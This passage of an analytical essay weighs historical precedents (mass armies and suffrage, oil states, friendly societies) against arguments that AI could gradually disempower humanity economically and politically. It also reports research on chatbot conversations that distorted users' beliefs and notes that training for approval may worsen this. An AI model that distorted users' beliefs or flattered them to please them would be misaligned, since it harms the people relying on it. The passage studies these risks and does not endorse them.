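Rulers have also needed ordinary men to fight. In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies became more equal when a larger share of their people took part in war. A king who relied on a few hundred armoured knights could ignore the peasants, but a government that needed millions of riflemen had to keep them healthy and reasonably loyal, and it had also taught them to use weapons.

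Britain's 1918 voting reform fits this argument well. Before the First World War, about two-fifths of men could not vote. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men at 21, and to those who had served in the war at 19. It also took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. In the United States, campaigners for a lower voting age used the slogan "Old enough to fight, old enough to vote", and the country lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War.

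The need for soldiers also encouraged welfare. British army doctors rejected so many volunteers for the Boer War that politicians began to address the health of the poor, and Parliament passed laws on school meals in 1906 and medical inspections of schoolchildren in 1907.

Countries have often had mass armies without broad voting rights, or broad voting rights without mass armies. Russia made all men liable for military service in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. New Zealand gave all men the vote in 1879 and women in 1893, without a mass army. Swiss men had long both voted and served in the army by the time Swiss women won the national vote in 1971. Mass armies probably did more to strengthen the demands people were already making through unions, parties and suffrage campaigns than to create them.

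Ross found that between 1985 and 1995, countries with larger armed forces relative to their workforce tended to be less democratic. This is a poor test of Andreski's argument, since a modern dictator may keep a large army to control his own people. Soldiers can therefore help a government ignore the rest of the population.

### After the need had gone

Most Western democracies later stopped conscripting men. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States ended the draft in 1973, and France and Germany followed in 2001 and 2011. None of them took the vote away from men who no longer had to fight. In the United States, 18-year-olds won the vote in 1971 and kept it when the draft ended two years later. Welfare states also survived, though governments have cut some benefits.

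Most surviving Union Army veterans were still drawing pensions in 1910, long after the government had stopped needing them as soldiers. Their military service had given them a claim to a pension, and their votes helped them enlarge it, because they were a large group that politicians wanted to please.

A right can therefore outlast the need that produced it, partly because people can use the right to defend it. A party that proposed to disenfranchise former soldiers would have to win an election in which they could vote. Courts, habit and the belief that every adult is entitled to vote also make disenfranchisement harder. By then, women in all these countries had won the vote without being liable to conscription, so few people still saw the vote as a reward for military service.

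However, governments that ended conscription still needed the same people to work and pay taxes, so a general strike or a tax revolt would have hurt them as much as before. We cannot tell how much of the protection came from the institutions and how much from this remaining dependence. Norway had both throughout, but Kuwait lacked the dependence from the start because its government had plenty of oil money before it had an elected assembly.

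The Pacific island of Nauru came closer to separating them. It became independent in 1968 with an elected parliament, and for decades it lived on phosphate. Foreign labourers did much of the mining. Nauru had no army, and no income tax until 2014. Voters kept removing governments during and after the boom, though their leaders squandered most of the money. But Nauru has only about ten thousand people, too few for Ross to include it in his data, and a minister there cannot easily avoid his voters.

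## What the precedents imply for provision by AI

Oil states still need people to run the wells, even if many of those workers come from abroad. Some researchers think AI could eventually remove the need for any human workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could then lose control of their economies, governments and cultures, even if nobody planned it and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Firms, officials and consumers would choose AI over people because it was cheaper or better, and each choice would leave people with a little less influence.

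### The gradual disempowerment argument

The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a firm, and partly because they cannot run without people's labour, taxes and participation.
2. AI could replace people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and votes and boycotts would lose force too.
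4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture would make one another worse.
5. People might be unable to reverse the result.

Economically, most people depend on selling their work. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of the American economy and labour's share of output at around 60 per cent for more than a century. People can buy coffee because employers need their work and pay them for it. If machines did the work, the money would go to whoever controlled the machines, and firms would have less reason to make what everyone else wanted. In the milder version, people live comfortably but direct a shrinking share of resources. In the worse version, machines outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.

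Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken that restraint. Elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and to draft them, and voters might find those laws impossible to understand.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to believe and repeat them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers eventually had none left to spread it. If AI systems wrote and passed on ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could survive without human believers.

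A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces the lost wages, but people now depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. AI companies could also use their profits to lobby for rules that let them replace more workers.

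### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) builds a similar argument on the history of oil states. In its example, an AI system does a junior office employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. Most firms sack nobody at first, but they hire fewer graduates, then none, and later replace the managers too. Once governments and companies earn their money from AI, they have less reason to pay for the schools, hospitals and courts that make people productive. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse". They expect it to be stronger than the curse of oil, because oil runs out and producing it still takes some human workers.

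But oil states have differed greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, overlooks this variety when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still have reasons to look after their citizens, does not depend on that mistake.

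Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. If so, people have leverage from the unrest they can cause as well as from the work and taxes they can withhold. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove the fear of revolt too. Oil never removed that fear, so oil states may be a poor guide to how badly a government with these technologies could behave.

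### Testing the argument against the earlier cases

The earlier replacements mostly changed how much people needed one another. They changed much less about how far providers needed people.

| Case | What people needed less from one another | What the provider still needed |
|---|---|---|
| British health insurance, 1911 | Lodge sick pay | Taxes, votes, soldiers and the societies' own staff |
| Israeli health insurance, 1995 | Health cover through a union federation | Taxes, votes, soldiers and labour |
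| Finland's independent unemployment fund | Cover through a union | Members' fees |
| Microfinance in southern India | Loans from neighbours | Repayments |
| Union Army pensions | A room in a relative's house | Votes |
| Oil wealth in Kuwait | Taxes to pay for public services | Little, until Iraq invaded |

Kuwait is the only case in which the provider could almost do without its people, and even there the ruling family needed citizens' loyalty after it lost the oil wells. The lodges, unions and villages therefore offer little direct evidence about what governments or firms would do if they needed nobody.

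The precedents give moderate support to the claim that institutions serve people better when the institutions need those people. Lodge doctors accepted low fees because they needed the work, and Britain widened the vote in 1918 after it had needed millions of soldiers. But New Zealand gave women the vote without a mass army, and Kuwait's foreign workers have no vote even though the economy would stop without them.

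No earlier provider replaced people as broadly as AI might. Insurance replaced the dues neighbours paid to support one another. Pensions replaced the housing that children gave their elderly parents much better than they replaced the care. Oil revenue replaced taxes, but oil states still needed foreign workers. The claim that AI could take over nearly everything has to rest on evidence about AI, since it has no precedent.

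The evidence that formal controls weaken is mixed. Kuwait's emirs suspended parliament three times, and oil seems to help dictatorships last. But democracies that ended conscription did not take away men's votes, Norway's parliament kept control of its oil money, and studies have found no average effect of oil on countries that were already democratic. The danger may therefore be greater in dictatorships, where citizens have few formal controls to defend themselves with.

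The Indian studies offer some evidence that losses spread, since even households that were unlikely to borrow lost ties after a lender arrived. But these were losses of relationships within one community, which is very different from a loss in the economy weakening a parliament. Outside provision also sometimes strengthened associations, as when Britain's 1911 Act brought recruits to the Foresters.

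The claim that the loss is permanent is the hardest to test. Ties in Hyderabad were still missing two years after the lender left, but churches increased their charity soon after welfare cuts, and Kuwait's parliament returned after the occupation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself make a loss permanent. People may still be able to overrule a system, replace it or change the institutions around it, so an argument for permanent disempowerment has to explain how all three would fail. The precedents suggest one way people might become less able to do these things.

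### Losing the means to bargain

People who stop needing one another may leave the organisations that bargain for them while their labour and taxes still give them bargaining power. By the time a government or employer needs them less, they may have no organisation left to secure lasting protection.

Suppose workers produce 60 per cent of a country's output and half of them belong to unions that could strike together. A joint strike would put 30 per cent of output at risk. Twenty years later, machines do more of the work and people produce only 30 per cent. If half the workers still belong to unions, a strike threatens 15 per cent of output. If only a fifth do, it threatens 6 per cent. The unions would have done best to bargain at the start, when the threat of a strike was strongest and could have won them something durable, such as a publicly owned share in AI companies.

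AI could contribute to both declines. An employee who asks a chatbot about unfair treatment has less reason to see a union representative, although the chatbot cannot call a strike. If enough people get advice and company from AI at home, those who prefer to go out will find fewer people to meet, as in the tea-shop model of the Indian villages.

This link between needing one another less and losing influence over a provider is an inference from several cases, none of which demonstrates all of it. The closest case is the Finnish unions, which lost members when employees could get the same insurance elsewhere, while employers still needed the workers. Yet collective agreements still covered most Finnish employees two decades later, so the fall in membership may overstate the unions' loss of power. People can also organise quickly when they have a reason to, as Britain's pandemic groups did,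 though doing neighbours' shopping is easier than negotiating with a government.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, fears almost the opposite problem. In an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he predicts that people without jobs would have far more time to protest. If everyone lived on a government income, each group would campaign for a larger share. Governments might restrict protest to keep order, and would have less to lose by doing so. He thinks Canada's government ended its pandemic lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because it needed people back at work. He also recalls the truckers who blocked the Canadian capital with their vehicles, and says that in future nobody will have a big truck to protest with.

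His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force governments to do this, and said people would still have money, votes and a strong interest in defending their rights. The two predictions also call for different remedies. People will need help to build associations if they are going to stop organising, but if they are going to organise constantly, they will need protection from governments that find them a nuisance.

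### Votes and property

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, answers the disempowerment argument by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The end of conscription only partly supports this reply, because the state still depended on the voters who kept their rights as taxpayers and workers.

Property might also protect them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the argument, says that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to the owners of capital, and that people could tax any wages the systems did earn at more than 50 per cent. A few people might still end up owning most of the capital, which could leave those with no savings and no job unprotected. The critique accepts that ownership might become this concentrated, but distinguishes this from a loss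 of power by humanity as a whole.

Duvenaud doubts that property is enough mainly because of what happened to the English aristocracy. He told 80,000 Hours that before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms in a much richer country.

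Many British landowners lost their land as well as their power. London Review of Books' *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, a review of David Cannadine's history, describes a financial collapse among many landed families between 1875 and 1925. Imports from the Americas pushed down the price of grain and meat. Property was also a weak defence once other people controlled the taxes on it. Income tax eventually rose to 19s 6d in the pound and death duties to 65 per cent.

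Millidge (2025) argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that the aristocrats could not simply buy the factories and railways, because most of the growth went to new firms that outsiders could not easily identify or invest in. Many founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they never needed an aristocrat's money. An investor today can buy shares in hundreds of large companies, but these give him only a small part of the gains from companies that are not yet publicly traded.

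Commenters on Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made a broader objection in a reply to Kulveit's (2025) forum post of the paper. He argued that individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and that most other people gained from industry. In an AI-dominated economy, people could likewise prosper by living off their property, as retired people do now. Barnett also thinks AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case their growing influence might be good for them as well.

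Another forum member, Ian Turner, replied that AI systems would probably manage capital better than people and might eventually own most of it. He and Barnett could both be right. Suppose people start with 90 per cent of all capital and earn 5 per cent a year, while AI systems start with 10 per cent and earn 8 per cent. If both reinvest everything, AI systems own half after 78 years, but people are then about 45 times richer than at the start. Their future after that depends on whether the law still protects their property, and a group with a shrinking share of wealth may have less say over the law.

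The decline of the aristocracy shows that owners can miss a new source of wealth and lose control of taxation, but it is an imperfect comparison for AI. It took generations, and the voters who replaced the landowners in power were people with good reasons to want schools, hospitals and pensions. Nobody knows whether AI-run companies would have any reason to want these things.

### Loyal agents

People might also use AI to defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with other machines. Duvenaud considers loyal AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, because they could warn people about a bad law or help them restrain a government.

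Economists use the term transaction costs for the effort of finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms and making sure everyone keeps to them. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, expects AI agents to greatly reduce this effort by negotiating on people's behalf. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes a hopeful case for decentralised coordination on the same basis. Easier negotiation could also help associations. A thousand tenants who have never met might agree on a joint demand in an afternoon if each had an agent that could negotiate within the terms he would accept.

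Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that loyal agents might fall short for two reasons. First, good advice does not solve every coordination problem, since governments can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. Second, a government that forbids AI to help terrorists may also forbid it to organise an effective protest, so ordinary people might get restricted versions while officials keep the full ones.

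Ownership is another difficulty. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter about agents that shop and bargain for consumers, says much will depend on whether the agents work within one company's platform or across several. An agent that can compare every seller gives its user a better outside option, while one confined to a single shop leaves the user dependent on the shop's owner.

Critics of the disempowerment argument can also point out that most people gained from earlier replacements. State sick pay reached workers whom the lodges had left out, pensions let old people live where they liked, and sons could move to better jobs. Duvenaud accepts that AI would probably make life better for the average person at first, because many goods and services would become cheaper. The historical gains are good evidence about this initial period but weaker evidence about a later one, because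 the governments that provided the benefits still needed the people who received them.

### How people used AI in 2025 and 2026

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for signs that Claude was weakening its users' judgement. An automated tool rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them. It rated the risk that a user might come to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that was not really his own, or hand over a personal decision or action and get a result at odds with his values.

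The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and appeared to send them unchanged. A few, including one who said "it wasn't me", later regretted doing so.

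Even a low rate can affect many people. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have up to 100,000 severe cases daily. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the assistant had changed, different people had started leaving ratings, or users had come to trust AI more. Users rated the moderate or severe cases more favourably than average, which suggests that a company training its system to please people could make the problem worse.

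The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could not see what users did afterwards. They covered only one company's chatbot and did not examine whether people would otherwise have consulted a friend, a doctor or nobody. The study's definition of disempowerment is much narrower than a loss of political influence. Losing a skill does not count unless it stops someone from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values, so a driver who relies on satellite navigation does not count as disempowered. Forgetting how to form associations, which Tocqueville worried about, would count only if people still wanted to act together and no longer could.

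There is less evidence about companionship. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (McCain and colleagues, 2025) found that 2.9 per cent of conversations were for these broad purposes, and that companionship and role play together made up less than half a per cent. In a four-week trial with 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), heavier users reported more loneliness and less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonelier people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether AI replaced human company.

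Some users become attached to AI models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, but brought it back after users protested. Duvenaud does not call this disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted, but he thinks it shows how readily people might campaign to give AI systems more resources. The reversal also shows that customers still had influence over a company that needed their subscriptions.

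Companies have also begun to sell personal agents. OpenAI has offered subscribers paying $20 a month an agent that can use websites for them. A subscription does not show how much someone relies on the agent, or whether the agent would act in its user's interests when they conflict with those of the company that supplies it.

Labour's share of American income bears more directly on the economic part of the argument. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of all the income in the economy, and their share has declined since about 1970. This measure leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so it is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give. Their argument would predict a falling share, but the decline began decades before AI could do much office work, so AI cannot have started it. Employees also still receive about half of all income, which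 means the economy still depends heavily on them.

### Providing AI through member-run bodies

Supplying AI through a union, cooperative or friendly society might preserve some leverage. The organization could buy AI services for its members, much as lodges hired doctors and as approved societies and union funds delivered insurance. Elected officers would choose the supplier, decide what the AI agents may do and keep the members' records, so that the organization could switch suppliers. This is an inference from how insurance worked, and nobody has tested it with AI.

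A member-run body would have more bargaining power than a single subscriber. If one person leaves because he dislikes a change to his agent, the company loses $20 a month. A union with 200,000 members could take away $4 million a month. The arrangement would also give people a practical reason to join, as unemployment insurance did in Finland, and some might then become interested in the union's other work.

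Drago and Laine want developers to align AI directly with individual users. This would protect people from disloyal agents, but it could also make associations less necessary. A worker whose own agent negotiates well for him has less reason to stay in a union, and if he leaves, the union is weaker for everyone else. Agents that could pool their users' demands would be less likely to have this effect.

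Members would need control in practice. The Prudential's approved society met the letter of the 1911 Act without giving members a lodge to attend, and a technology company could easily do the same. Officers would also need to keep control over important decisions. Lodge officers lost that control when the state scheme took over doctors' pay and most of the money. If people could get an identical agent elsewhere for less, many would probably leave, as Finnish employees did when an independent fund offered the same insurance.

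A government could prevent this by subsidising only the member-run bodies or by requiring everyone to join one. Either policy would give the bodies power over people who had nowhere else to go. Lodges turned away women, the sick and people of other races, so any body favoured in this way would have to admit everyone and let members switch to another.

Even a well-run body would depend on its suppliers. Lodges could keep a doctor's fees low because other doctors wanted his post. If only two or three companies made the best AI systems, members could threaten to leave but would have few other suppliers to choose from. A body that could run a model on its own computers would be in a stronger position, though the model might be less capable.

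The design would also not make governments or employers need people's labour. At best, it would keep people organised while they still had labour and taxes to withhold, and help them use their votes afterwards. The friendly societies won a place in the 1911 scheme because the government could not easily run it without them, and they lost that place in 1948, when it could manage without them. A member-run body for AI would therefore need to secure its legal rights early, while suppliers and governments still had a reason to deal with it.
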